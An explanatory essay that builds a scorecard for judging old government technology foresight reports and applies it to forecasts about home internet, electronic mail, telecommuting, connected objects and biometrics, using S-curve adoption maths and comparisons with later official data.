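# How accurate government technology foresight reports were about diffusion into daily life

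## What is a foresight report, and how can it be scored?

Technology foresight is the organised study of possible futures for science and technology. Governments pay for it to help them decide which research to fund, which laws to draft and which risks to prepare for. Japan has surveyed its experts about every five years since 1971, the US Congress and US intelligence agencies commissioned reports, and many European governments took up the practice in the 1990s. Much of the reports' content concerns daily life. Their writers expected households to go online, travellers to identify themselves by fingerprint or face, small drones to be used for civilian work, and doctors to choose treatments based on patients' genes. Enough time has passed to compare many of these expectations with what happened.

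Most of the material comes from seven bodies. RAND, a non-profit research organisation in California, has advised the US government since the 1940s. One of its clients is the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which writes long-range assessments for US policymakers and published the *Global Trends* series. That series may have ended. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence decided to close the Strategic Futures Group, the unit that produced the series. In its *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) accused the group of pushing a political agenda in a draft of the 2025 edition.

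The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised the US Congress from 1972 until Congress stopped its funding in 1995. According to the article *Technology foresight*, the United States avoids central planning of science, and OTA's assessments were one of its substitutes for a national foresight programme. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, publishes a yearly forecast that includes drones.

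The Institute for Prospective Technological Studies (IPTS), a Seville branch of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, was responsible for explaining what new technology implied for society, the economy and politics. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) now runs Japan's surveys. The UK Foresight programme began as "Technology Foresight" in 1994, according to a chronology by the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2024). The Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser, runs it today.

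### Foresight, forecast, scenario

A forecast states what will happen, by when or with what likelihood, in a way that people can later check. *From forecasting to foresight processes* (Cuhls, 2003) describes foresight as going further than forecasting, because it also builds networks among the people involved and prepares decisions. A scenario is a story of a possible future that its writers use to raise issues, whether or not they think it likely.

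Official usage is less consistent than this. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) treats scenarios as a foresight tool, while RAND's researchers, citing the academic literature, distinguish foresight from both forecasts and scenarios. In Britain, "Foresight" is also the brand name of a long-running series of government projects. In Germany in the 1970s and early 1980s, according to Cuhls et al. (2024), people often took such studies to be predictions and part of state planning. By the end of the 1990s, the word meant nearly the opposite. In 1999, Hariolf Grupp and Harold Linstone tied it to the idea that nobody can work out the future of science and technology by extrapolating. *Schwerpunktthema*, the introduction to a journal issue on foresight, reproduces the passage.

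These differences matter less for scoring than they might seem to, because individual sentences can be checked. A sentence that gives a date or a likelihood is a forecast, even if the report isn't labelled as one.

### "We were not predicting"

Several foresight publications say that they do not make predictions. RAND's study for the NIC, *The Global Technology Revolution 2020* (2006), describes its contents in the preface as "foresights (not predictions or forecasts)". *Biometrics at the Frontiers* (2005), written by the Joint Research Centre's IPTS for a committee of the European Parliament, presents four scenarios of life in 2015 as likely applications "rather than a prediction of possible outcomes". The German essay *Foresight statt Prognosen* ("foresight instead of forecasts") says more bluntly that it cannot deliver predictions. It works with assumptions about several futures and avoids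 the word "forecast" because the word suggests a fixed and deterministic view.

There are good reasons not to score some foresight reports as forecasts. If a ministry commissions four scenarios that contradict one another, at least three must fail when each is scored as a forecast. But if the ministry finds a policy that would work in all four, the exercise has served its purpose, and the Government Office for Science defends the method on these grounds. A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. IPTS expected biometrics to spread and wanted European legislators to act first. If they had followed that advice and restricted biometrics enough to stop the spread, the forecast would have been wrong.

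Some of the benefit of foresight studies may be unrelated to their accuracy. For *Results and Impact of National Foresight-Studies*, Meissner sent a questionnaire to the leaders of national studies in 38 countries and received replies from 35. Meissner concluded that the studies improved cooperation between research, industry and government, and that about 80% of the countries used the results to set research and other priorities. Meissner also reports that evaluators judged the earliest generation of foresight on the accuracy of its predictions, and later generations on the priorities and networks they produced.

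The evidence for these benefits is thin. Meissner rated each country's study on eight equally weighted criteria and found that the ratings rose with national innovation performance, but innovative countries may run better-organised studies. Meissner concedes that nobody could yet measure the value of the studies in a statistically reliable way. The figure on priorities also weakens the defence it is meant to support, because a government that sets its research budget by a list of expected technologies is relying on those technologies to arrive.

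The same reports do contain forecasts. RAND's researchers rated 56 applications for the year 2020 on two scales. One was technical feasibility, defined as "the likelihood that the application will be possible on a commercial basis" and graded from highly feasible to highly unlikely. They also selected 16 of the applications and wrote, without hedging, that the leading scientific nations, including Japan, Germany and the United States, would have the capacity to put all of them into use. The Joint Research Centre made a stronger forecast, calling the use of biometrics by governments "both inevitable and necessary". It expected commercial uses to follow once the public had grown used to the technology at borders, and named this mechanism the "diffusion effect".

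It is fairest to score only the claims in each report that commit to a development, a date, a likelihood or a sequence, and to leave out stories told to start a discussion. A low score then means that the forecasts were poor, whether or not the exercise was useful. The German authors' worry about determinism doesn't apply to forecasts stated as likelihoods, because a forecast of a 30% chance of rain doesn't imply that tomorrow's weather is fixed.

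### Working, on sale, in common use

AT&T showed its Picturephone, a telephone with a screen and camera, at the New York World's Fair in 1964, and sold a video-calling service to offices in Pittsburgh from 1970. Video calls became an ordinary habit about forty years later, on other companies' devices. A writer in 1965 who forecast that "video telephones will arrive by 1970" would have been right that the technology would work and be on sale by then. But most readers would have understood the forecast to mean everyday use, and in that sense it would have been wrong by decades.

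Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of users, as distinct from its invention or first sale. The usual measure is the adoption rate, the share of people, households or organisations that use the technology at a given date. Most of the trouble in scoring old reports arises when a writer predicts the date of one event, such as first sale, and readers take it as the date of another, such as widespread use.

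Japan's surveys show how easily this happens, although their definitions are unusually careful. They are Delphi surveys, in which experts answer in repeated rounds and see the group's earlier answers between rounds. NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) gives two dates for nearly every topic. "Scientific and technological realization" means that the technical conditions exist, and "social realization" means that people can use the result as a product or service. The experts expected farm robots able to replace human workers to reach the first stage in 2026 and the second in 2029. According to MEXT, Japan's science ministry, the questionnaire asked for the first date when the topic would be realized somewhere in the world, including Japan, so one working example in one country was enough.

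Neither date shows how many farms will have the robots. The survey specifies a level of use only where the drafters wrote one into the topic, as they did in one on blockchain currencies carrying at least 30% of ordinary people's everyday payments. So NISTEP's report that about 90% of its 702 topics will be "applied to society" by 2035 is a checkable claim about availability, though it is easy to misread as one about daily life.

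RAND made a related distinction for countries. A country "acquires" an application when it can develop or buy it, and "implements" it when it puts the application in place and gets significant gains from it nationwide. But RAND's technical rating concerns whether an application is commercially possible, which is the on-sale event.

### The S-curve

Adoption rates usually follow an S-curve. A few enthusiasts or well-funded organisations start, growth speeds up as prices fall and people copy their neighbours, and then it slows because few non-users remain. The simplest formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

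p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here p(t) is the share of households that have adopted by year t, t0 is the year in which half of them have, and k sets the steepness of the curve. The odds of adoption, p/(1 − p), grow by the same percentage every year, so their logarithm is a straight line: ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(t − t0).

Take an invented device. A report says that 40% of households will have it by year 15. In the event 10% have it in year 15, and the figure reaches 40% in year 22. Putting the two true values into the straight-line form gives

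- year 15: ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.197 = k(15 − t0)
- year 22: ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.405 = k(22 − t0)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 7k = 1.792, so k is about 0.26 a year and t0 is about year 23.6. The report's forecast was too high by a factor of four and seven years early. These two figures measure the same error, the first as a vertical gap from the curve at year 15 and the second as a horizontal gap at 40%.

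The size of the vertical gap depends heavily on when one looks. Slide the whole true curve seven years to the left, so that it passes through the report's 40% in year 15, and compare the two:

| Year | Forecast curve | True curve | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.9% | 5.8 |
| 15 | 40% | 10% | 4.0 |
| 30 | 97% | 84% | 1.2 |

The forecast is off by seven years in every row, but it looks absurd to a critic who checks in year 5 and good to one who checks in year 30. This is why a score should include both the ratio and the error in years wherever the data allow.

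The equivalence fails for the many technologies that level off well short of universal adoption, because the formula above assumes that everybody eventually adopts. A second device might stop growing at 30% of households, with its midpoint near year 19. In year 10, 3.0% of households use the first device and 2.8% use the second, a difference too small for a survey to detect. By year 30, the figures are 84% and 28%. A forecast of 40% for the second device can't be scored as a timing error, because its use never reaches 40%. A forecaster in year 10 has almost no evidence about which path a device will follow, and this makes long-range adoption forecasts hard, more than any lack of imagination does.

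According to the Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* case study, forecasts from past trends are insufficient because they assume that the world will stay broadly the same. That is a fair objection to straight-line forecasts. If adoption follows the S-curve, a forecast that two more households in every hundred will buy the first device each year will be far too high in year 5 (10% against less than 1%), about right in year 23 and far too low in year 30 (60% against 84%). An S-curve also uses past data, but it allows for the change of pace. It does not account for a new law or a pandemic, so the objection still applies to such events.

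### Five points and four verdicts

The reports predicted more than adoption rates. IPTS was more interested in how biometrics would spread from border posts to shops than in what percentage of people would use them. The scorecard therefore has five points.

| Point | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Did people start using the technology for the purpose named? | Products, services or public programmes with real users |
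| Extent | What share of people, households or organisations use it? | Adoption surveys and official counts, as forecast ÷ outcome |
| Timing | When did use reach the level named? | The same counts, in years early or late |
| Route | Who adopted first, for what purpose, and how did it spread from them to others? | The order of events and the reasons behind each step |
| Consequences | Did the expected effects on privacy, health, work or law follow? | Studies of those effects, where somebody has made them |

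Each point gets one of four verdicts. "Right" means the outcome matches the claim as an informed official would have understood it on the day of publication. "Partly right" means a substantial part of the claim holds, for instance when the use appeared but only among specialists. "Wrong" means the outcome contradicts the claim. "Cannot be scored" applies when the claim is too vague to be proved wrong, its target date has not arrived, nobody has measured the outcome, or the report does not address the point. Reports are not penalised for leaving a point out. A verdict that no published evaluation supports is labelled a judgement.

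In the example of the invented device, the forecasters were right about use and wrong about extent. If they had expected offices to buy it first and families to follow, but schools turned out to be the channel, they were at best partly right about route. They were also seven years early on timing, but that is the same error as the one on extent, and counting it twice would make the report look worse than it was. Extent and timing are still separate points because many reports give a date with no level, or a level with no date.

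Numerical forecasts also need a baseline, since a forecast can be far from the truth and still beat a guess that takes no effort. The two usual baselines assume that nothing changes or that the recent trend continues. In year 0, when the report came out, 0.24% of households had the device, up from 0.18% a year earlier. The baselines for year 15, when the true figure was 10%, are as follows.

| Forecast for year 15 | Value | Gap in percentage points | Out by a factor of |
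|---|---|---|---|
| The report | 40% | 30 too high | 4 |
| No change | 0.24% | 9.8 too low | 42 |
| Same yearly gain in points | 1.0% | 9 too low | 10 |
| Same yearly growth in per cent | 11% | 1 too high | 1.1 |

The report's forecast is less accurate than an assumption of no change when error is measured in percentage points, but much more accurate when it is measured as a ratio. The right measure depends on the purpose: percentage points suit a planner who must build capacity for the device, and ratios suit an analyst who wants to know whether the forecasters anticipated its growth. The assumption of steady percentage growth scores best, but it can't hold over the long run because it passes 100% of households around year 24.

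For yes-or-no claims, the no-change baseline is to predict that the technology will not be in use by the forecast date. This baseline can be very hard to beat on a long list of exotic technologies.

### Vague wording, hindsight and famous reports

The easiest way for a forecaster to avoid being wrong is to leave out the date, the population or the threshold. RAND's summary, for example, says the technologies "will be applied in some guise or other", which no outcome in 2020 could have contradicted. Elsewhere, RAND defined "pervasive sensors" as sensors in most public areas, which can be checked. Selecting technologies on several measures at once causes a subtler problem. RAND chose its 16 leading applications by a combination of likelihood, market demand and the number of sectors affected, so cheap self-sufficient housing made the list although the researchers rated it technically unlikely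 by 2020. Quoting the list as "what RAND predicted" would therefore misstate RAND's view of that housing. A claim that comes with a definition should be scored against that definition. If the wording would fit either outcome, the claim should be marked "cannot be scored", even if a generous reader could count it as a hit.

People often read old forecasts generously because they know what happened. Someone who owns a smartphone is likely to see a prediction of it in an old paragraph about portable information. Meissner cites advice from Luke Georghiou and Michael Keenan to evaluate a foresight exercise while it is running or straight afterwards, before hindsight and lost records distort the findings. This works for judging how well the organisers ran it, but nobody can judge accuracy until the forecast's horizon has passed. The next best way to limit hindsight is to write down the claim, its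 date and what would count as failure before looking up the outcome.

Asking experts to remember what once seemed likely is a poor substitute, because their opinions change with events. The science journalist 小岩井 (2026) (Koiwai) gives an example from the Japanese surveys. In 2019 experts gave an ultra-light sensor for detecting infections an importance score of 1.00, on a scale from −2 to +2. In the 2021 follow-up, during the pandemic, it scored 1.44 and rose to sixth place. Only one of the five topics that experts ranked highest in the twelfth survey, which NISTEP published in March 2026, had been in the top ten in 2021.

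The last risk is a biased choice of reports. People remember forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong, so a sample of remembered forecasts doesn't show how good forecasts usually were. Choosing reports by technology introduces a different bias. The internet, biometrics, civilian drones and genomics all exist and found users, so a comparison built on them will make official forecasters look good on the first point of the scorecard, though not necessarily on the other four. It will also leave out reports that confidently predicted technologies that never arrived. The best protection is to score complete lists, such as RAND's 56 applications and NISTEP's 702 topics, which were written before anyone knew the outcomes. RAND's list includes hydrogen cars and brain implants as well as hybrid cars.

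## Did official reports foresee how the internet would enter the home?

In June 1982, researchers in California told the US National Science Foundation that 40% of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. Videotex sent text and simple graphics from a central computer to a terminal or adapted television by telephone line or cable, and households could send requests back. The Web was still almost ten years away, so the researchers had to describe life online in terms of a product that hardly anyone had bought.

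### Videotex and Minitel

The researchers worked for the Institute for the Future, a private organisation. Their study cost $250,000, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982). The institute's archive also lists a background report and papers for a workshop on technical standards from the year before. Walton (1982) reported in *Education Week* that the researchers expected family life and public schooling to change dramatically over twenty years. They also imagined an "electronic cottage", where families would do paid information work together at home, and warned that privacy would become a difficult issue.

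Census Bureau surveys found internet access in 26% of American homes in December 1998 and in 41.5% in August 2000. The 2000 figure is very close to the 40% forecast eighteen years earlier, when the starting point was almost zero. Whether the forecast was fully correct depends on what counts as videotex. Kevin Kelly, who raised the question on his blog The Technium, accepts that videotex did arrive if the word means the combination of communications and computing.

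Walton's account supports the generous reading. The researchers acknowledged that the technology had no single accepted name, so an official in 1982 could fairly have taken the forecast to be about what people would do on a screen at home. Their explanation of how the technology would reach homes is much weaker. They expected two-way cable television to grow from 60,000 homes in 1981 to 10 million by 1990, partly because federal rules required cable systems to be convertible and partly because most local franchises would soon come up for renewal. But cable companies kept earning their money from one-way television. The Federal Communications Commission counted about 3.6 million cable broadband lines at the end of 2000, and the number passed 10 million only in 2002, twelve years late. Because the forecast missed this intermediate target by so much, its success on the final one was probably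 partly luck.

American videotex failed quickly. Knight-Ridder, a newspaper company, opened a service called Viewtron in Florida in 1983 and closed it in 1986. Customers had to buy or rent a special terminal and pay a subscription to see pages the operator had chosen. Few households joined, so other firms had little reason to offer services that might have attracted more. Families instead bought personal computers for schoolwork, games and work brought home from the office. In the 1990s they could connect those computers to the internet with a modem and a monthly fee, and anybody could publish on the Web without an operator's permission.

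In France, videotex succeeded. From the early 1980s the state telephone administration gave subscribers a small terminal, the Minitel, for free, and defended the expense partly by pointing to savings on printed directories. By 1990 it had distributed more than five million terminals in a country of about 21 million households. Private firms, including newspapers and chat-line operators, ran most of the services. The administration charged callers by the minute on their telephone bills and passed much of the money to these firms, so they could earn an income without billing customers themselves. People booked trains, checked bank accounts and flirted on Minitel years before most Americans went online. US officials knew about Minitel, and a 1988 report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, listed its terminal counts alongside American figures for home computers and modems.

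Free terminals removed the obstacle that had stopped Viewtron. But a Minitel was a screen and keyboard that couldn't run new software, and the network stayed largely French. In 2000 a much smaller share of French than of American households had internet access. Minitel may not have caused the gap, because fewer French homes had computers. The service closed in 2012.

### Electronic mail and the letter post

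A second 1982 study, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service*, addressed for Congress the narrower question of how many letters would be left to deliver. Roy Amara, the Institute's president, sat on its advisory panel, and his colleague Robert Johansen worked on it as a contractor. The two studies' shared expectation of terminals in the home was therefore not reached independently.

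OTA's analysts used surveys of the 93 billion pieces of mail that Americans sent in 1977, sorted by content and by type of sender and receiver. They judged that electronic systems could carry two-thirds or more of this mail. For each kind of mail, they chose the years in which an electronic substitute would replace 5% and 75% of it, and drew an S-curve through those points. They subtracted the mail replaced by electronic payments first, then calculated electronic messaging's share of the remainder. In the base case, they assumed that demand for mail before these losses would grow by 2% a year, the average since 1900.

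The table compares that base case with the Postal Service's own counts, in billions of pieces.

| Year | OTA base case | Delivered | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 116 | 140 | 0.83 |
| 1990 | 118 | 166 | 0.71 |
| 1995 | 106 | 181 | 0.59 |
| 2000 | 89 | 208 | 0.43 |

The Office of Technology Assessment also estimated that mail volume in 2000 would be 70 to 110 billion pieces "under any plausible scenario". The actual volume was nearly double the top of that range. A forecast of no change from the 110 billion pieces of mail in 1981 would have been more accurate than the base case. Assuming 3% growth a year and no electronic mail gives 193 billion, only 7% too low.

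The forecast's first error was the assumption that computers would only reduce mail, when they also made it cheaper to send. Third-class mail, which is mostly advertising, grew from about 30 billion pieces in 1980 to about 90 billion in 2000, as firms used databases to address millions of households. First-class mail grew from 60 billion to over 100 billion, much of it bills and statements. The forecast treated the underlying growth of mail as a fixed rate, unrelated to the technology being studied. By 1985 it was already 24 billion pieces too low, long before household email could have mattered.

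The method is also very sensitive to the chosen starting year. For letters between households, the analysts assumed that home computers would carry 5% by 1987 and 75% by 2007. In the logistic formula these two points give

k = [ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.05/0.95)] / 20 ≈ 0.20 a year

and a share of 42% in 2000. If the curve keeps its shape but reaches 5% in 1997 instead, the share in 2000 is 9%. So a ten-year error about when home computers would become ordinary correspondence machines reduces the forecast loss of letters by almost four-fifths, and in 1982 there were no sales figures that could have settled the date.

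A third error concerned hybrid mail, which companies would send electronically and the Postal Service would print and deliver by hand. The Postal Service had launched such a service, E-COM, in January 1982. OTA's analysts thought an earlier industry estimate of 25 billion hybrid messages a year was too high, but the 7 to 17 billion they advised Congress to plan for after twenty years was still far too high. E-COM took only mailings of at least 200 messages of up to two pages, as The Postal Record's *E-COM* (2023) recounts, and the Postal Service shut it down in 1985.

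FedTech's *The Postal Service's 30-Year Relationship with Email* (2013) cites OTA's study as evidence that the government knew thirty years earlier that email would disrupt the post. Mail volume did decline, but it peaked at 213 billion pieces in 2006, fourteen years after the latest date OTA had thought likely. By 2024 it had fallen to about 112 billion, roughly its 1981 level. OTA had told Congress that its figures were not a prediction and that readers should look at the general trend, but the trend was also wrong for the whole period the study covered. The main practical consequence OTA projected was a postal workforce 20 to 25% smaller in 2000 than in 1980. GAO, Congress's auditor, also raised the prospect of significant cuts by 2000 in *Implications of Electronic Mail for the Postal Service's Work Force* (1981). The Postal Service employed more people in 2000 than in 1980.

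### Working from home

By 1993 personal computers were common in offices, and Congress wanted to know whether they could reduce traffic. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Transportation Implications of Telecommuting* (1993) estimated that 2 million employees telecommuted in 1992, working at home or at a nearby centre on days when they would otherwise have travelled to work. It forecast 3.1 to 6.2 million telecommuters for 1997 and 7.5 to 15 million for 2002, or 5.2 to 10.4% of the labour force.

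The upper figure came from Jack Nilles, a consultant who promoted telecommuting. He expected it to grow very fast in the early 1990s, then steadily, and to level off around 2030 at 60 to 70% of "information workers", people who mainly handle information at work. The Department's analysts thought the implied growth of 22% a year might be unrealistic, so they used a rule of thumb and halved his figure for 2002 to get the lower bound. Both ends of the range therefore depend on his forecast. To support the fast start, the analysts cited office computers, whose numbers had grown sixteenfold in seven years, and a telephone survey in which telecommuting had grown fivefold in two years.

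The number of telecommuters in 2002 is hard to establish because definitions differ. A looser definition gave 6.6 million for 1992, more than three times the Department's figure. The closest match to the Department's definition is a Bureau of Labor Statistics count from May 2001, which found about 3.4 million employees with a formal arrangement for paid work at home. The Department's lower bound was about twice that count, and its upper bound was more than four times as high. Including employees with informal arrangements would narrow the gap, but the upper bound would probably still be too high.

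The Department of Transportation's forecast of where people would telecommute was more clearly wrong. It expected half of all telecommuters in 2002 to use telework centres, which were shared offices near people's homes, and telecommuters to spend an average of three to four days a week away from the main office. Its analysts reasoned that managers would worry less about staff working in a centre than at home, and that centres would have better equipment. They also admitted that centres were expensive and slow to set up. Centres never became a common place to work, and home equipment soon became good enough that people didn't need them.

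The share of people who worked mainly from home rose from 5.7% in 2019 to 17.9% in 2021, during the pandemic, then fell to 13.3% in 2024, according to official figures in Transportational's *Telework Rates Have Stabilized at Twice Pre-Pandemic Levels*. By a broader measure, from the government's time-use survey, 24% of workers did some or all of their work at home in 2019, 34% in 2022 and 35% in 2025, according to Axios' *Remote work continues to thrive* (2026). Fox (2025), in *The Great Shift to Remote Work Has Hit a New Normal*, also found a stable level, with a little under 28% of paid full days worked from home in both 2024 and 2025. For 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 35.4 million people who worked at home for pay, 22.4% of everyone at work, and 16.6 million of them did so for all their hours.

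The Department's analysts had written that telecommuting "cannot be mandated". In 2020 state governors ordered offices closed, and within weeks millions of employers had to try what they had put off testing for decades. No forecaster in 1993 could have predicted when this would happen, but the analysts did identify what was holding telecommuting back. They judged that the telephone services of the day were adequate for most telecommuting and that the main limits were managers' lack of trust, employees' fears for their careers and the effort of changing how firms worked. Use stayed high after the orders ended, which is consistent with their judgment but doesn't prove it, because workers in 2020 also had broadband and video calls that few had in 2002.

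Nilles's long-term ceiling looks more accurate than the ten-year forecast based on his curve. If information workers make up 59% of the workforce, as the Department projected for 2002, his ceiling of 60 to 70% of them equals 35 to 41% of all workers. The time-use figure for 2025 has reached the bottom of that range, but it includes people who only finish some work at home in the evening. The stricter count, 22.4%, is below the range.

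The analysts expected telecommuting to save up to about 2% of the fuel used by passenger cars in 2002. They warned that other drivers might fill the emptier roads and that the effects on transport probably couldn't be measured directly, so the forecast can't be checked.

### Homes and objects that respond

Around 2000, forecasters shifted their attention from connecting households to connecting the things inside them. In *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010*, Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues (2001) wrote four stories for the European Commission's advisory group on information technology, with the help of 35 experts. "Ambient intelligence" meant computing built into rooms, vehicles and goods, which would recognise people and respond to them. In one story, a business traveller named Maria carries a single personal device in place of a laptop, a telephone and an organiser. In another,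 a woman asks aloud for somebody to share a ride to work, and her refrigerator reads tags on the food to help with the shopping list.

Ducatel and colleagues wanted to show what life "might be like", so most of the detail falls outside the scoring rules. But all the stories assume that the intelligence would sit in people's surroundings. In 2010 researchers in the field were still building demonstration systems, often from scratch, while smartphones were starting to take over many of the same functions. The smartphone resembles Maria's device, and ride-matching reached the public as a phone application. Eden (2026), in *How close are we to a vision for 2010?*, was still comparing the present with the stories twenty-five years after they appeared.

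The National Intelligence Council's *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008) set a later date for a similar idea. Analysts at SRI Consulting Business Intelligence narrowed a list of 102 technologies to the six most likely to strengthen or weaken US power by 2025. One was the "Internet of Things", and they wrote that by 2025 internet nodes "may reside" in food packages, furniture and paper documents. They combined two uncertainties, how fast the technology would develop and how widely it would spread, into four scenarios. In "Connected Niches", connected devices are common in workplaces but not in households. In "Ambient Interaction", they are common in both, and by 2017 shoppers leave most stores without stopping at a till. In "Slowly But Surely", the technology becomes pervasive around 2035. In "Fast Burn", it starts quickly in a few industries and then stalls.

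A prediction that something "may" happen can't be proven wrong, and the four scenarios cover nearly every outcome, so the only fair test is of what they have in common. All four correctly include connected devices in industry and health care. They disagree about homes, where the outcome is mixed. Connected televisions, speakers, doorbells and thermostats were ordinary purchases by 2025, but connected furniture and food packages were not, and walk-through shopping remained unusual. Manufacturers that wanted a phone to read something on a package mostly printed a square barcode for its camera, which costs almost nothing. "Slowly But Surely" is probably the closest of the four scenarios, but the date it describes hasn't arrived.

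The National Intelligence Council's contractors were more accurate about consequences. They warned that careless security would let criminals exploit connected objects in large numbers, much as criminals had already taken over home computers to send spam. In October 2016 attackers used malicious software called Mirai to take control of poorly protected cameras, video recorders and routers. They used these devices to flood a company that directs internet traffic with requests, and many users could not reach Twitter or Netflix for hours.

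### Scores, and a test of the usual explanation

The verdicts in this table are judgements on the evidence above.

| Forecast | Use | Extent | Timing | Route | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videotex (1982) | Right | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Partly right |
| Electronic mail (1982) | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right | Wrong |
| Telecommuting (1993) | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Cannot be scored |
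| Ambient intelligence (2001) | Partly right | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Partly right | Cannot be scored |
| Connected objects (2008) | Partly right | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Right |

OTA was partly right about how electronic messages would reach homes. It correctly expected offices to adopt them first, but it also expected hybrid mail to serve as a bridge, which did not happen.

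A common explanation for this record is that the forecasters foresaw the uses but tied them to a centrally run terminal service, and so missed the open network, the phone and advertising. The part about uses is well supported, since messages, bill payment, home shopping and remote work all appear in the American studies and all became routine.

The part of the explanation about a central service fits the videotex study but fits the others badly. OTA's analysts expected offices to exchange messages over several competing networks, and they named agreement on technical standards as a main factor in how fast this would grow, which is close to what the internet's common protocols later provided. The Department of Transportation's analysts cited the internet, whose traffic had grown fivefold between 1990 and 1992, as an example of how fast an innovation can spread. Minitel also counts against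 the explanation, since a centrally run network did reach millions of homes once the state had paid for the terminals. Viewtron's price and shortage of users seem to explain its failure better than central control alone.

The forecasts for 2000 and 2002 lost little accuracy by missing the phone, because Americans then went online mainly through personal computers at home and at work. Foreseeing the phone matters much more for the two later studies, whose target dates fall in the smartphone period. Of these, Ducatel and colleagues included the personal device in their first story.

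The explanation is half right about advertising. OTA's analysts expected advertisers to be among the first users of home videotex, but treated them only as mailers who would switch to a new medium. They did not consider that advertisers might pay for everybody's news and messages. Advertisers who had tried videotex would not take it seriously until it was in more than a fifth of homes and they had proof that people used it often. Advertising could therefore pay for services once an audience existed, but something else had to create that audience. In France it was the free terminal, and in the United States it was a computer that families had bought for other reasons.

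The explanation also doesn't account for the two largest numerical errors. OTA's analysts understood the technology reasonably well but predicted less than half the actual number of letters, because they assumed that a new medium reduces use of the old one. The Department of Transportation's analysts identified the right technology and obstacles, but their lower bound for telecommuting was about twice the official count because they only halved Nilles's forecast. They cited the spread of office computers to show that such fast growth was possible, while granting that the two changes were not directly comparable. A firm can buy a computer quickly, but telecommuting required managers to change how they supervised people, and most did so only when they had no choice.

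## Did biometrics spread the way official reports expected?

The "diffusion effect" was the Joint Research Centre's 2005 forecast to the European Parliament that commercial uses of biometrics would follow border checks. The forecast started from governments' power to introduce people to biometrics by making them a condition of travel, whereas the makers of connected refrigerators had to persuade individual households to buy them.

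A biometric is a physical or behavioural feature that a machine can measure, such as a fingerprint, a face, a voice or the pattern of the iris. The system records a sample when a person enrols, usually as a compact code called a template, and compares later samples with it. Samples from the same person vary, so the operator has to decide how close a match must be. A stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more rightful users.

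### The diffusion effect

The Parliament's civil liberties committee asked for the study in June 2004. The United States had started fingerprinting and photographing foreign visitors, and in December 2004 EU ministers agreed to put face images and fingerprints into passports. The researchers therefore assumed that borders would use biometrics and asked what would follow.

The researchers thought biometrics would spread mainly through habit. Travellers who were used to biometrics would stop associating them with criminals and accept them for entering private buildings, proving their identity online, and even for fun. The researchers also described a market mechanism. Passports would be Europe's first truly large deployment of biometrics, so government purchases could create competing suppliers and push them towards common standards, and private firms could then buy from them.

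They were less confident that people would choose biometrics freely, and wrote that it remained to be seen whether anybody would volunteer because a system was convenient. The experts they consulted were unsure that convenience would give companies enough reason to invest.

The detailed chapters also describe a different route, in which consumer devices rather than borders would lead people to accept biometrics. Fingerprint readers were becoming cheap and portable, so the researchers thought fingerprints were likely to experience "a large diffusion effect, with digital devices". According to an annex, readers in consumer electronics might also help fingerprinting lose its association with crime. Ashbourn (2005), in *Social Implications of the Wide Scale Implementation of Biometric and Related Technologies*, a background paper for the same study, described fingerprint readers as an ordinary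 computer component that manufacturers were already building into notebooks, keyboards and even mobile phones. But Ashbourn found that mainstream use had grown slowly, and expected large government schemes to change that.

### A teenager's day in 2015

The researchers illustrated the spread of biometrics with four stories set in 2015, and said the particular technology in each was only an example. A fair test should therefore give more weight to whether people used biometrics for the purpose described than to which part of the body the machine read.

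The everyday-life story is the diary of Constantin, a teenager who gets into trouble for helping a friend cheat the school canteen. The verdicts below are judgements. "Partly right" means people used biometrics for the predicted purpose, but with a different body feature or only in some places.

| Item in the diary | What people mostly used in 2015 | Verdict for 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Iris reader in the school canteen | Cash, cards, and fingerprint readers in many British schools | Partly right |
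| Fingerprint reader in the car's ignition | Keys and electronic fobs | Wrong |
| Face and voice check at the nursery door | Staff and door codes, with fingerprint readers at some nurseries | Partly right |
| Face template on an over-65s' bus pass | A printed photograph | Wrong |
| Iris lock on each person's files at home | Passwords, and fingerprints on newer phones and some laptops | Partly right |
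| Teddy bear that knows its owner's voice | Talking toys that could not tell one child from another | Wrong |
| Hand reader on the cooker | Child locks worked by a button | Wrong |
| Computer game locked to the buyer's fingerprint | Online accounts and passwords | Wrong |

None of the eight predictions was fully right, and the partial successes were due in part to biometrics already being in use. The researchers noted that schools were using fingerprints to control access to cafeterias and libraries, and that laptops with fingerprint readers were on sale. A forecaster who assumed in 2005 that existing uses would continue would have done about as well.

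Some of the failed predictions later came true in a different form. In 2018, Hyundai announced a car with a fingerprint starter for a few markets. Moscow's metro began letting passengers pay by face in 2021, though it checks faces against a central system rather than a template on a card. Google's and Amazon's home speakers became able to distinguish family members by voice in 2017. Other predicted uses disappeared because a simpler method worked. A game publisher that wants to prevent copying can require an online account, which needs no extra hardware and, unlike a fingerprint check, isn't affected by a cut finger.

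Constantin's tricks for fooling biometric systems proved more realistic than his gadgets. He fools the canteen's cheap reader with a high-resolution print of his own iris. In 2017 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, unlocked a Samsung phone with a printed photograph of the owner's iris and a contact lens. The researchers also warned that criminals might turn to violence if sensors accepted only live fingers. In March 2005, within weeks of the report's completion, car thieves in Malaysia cut off the end of a man's finger to start his Mercedes.

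### Shops, hospitals and airports

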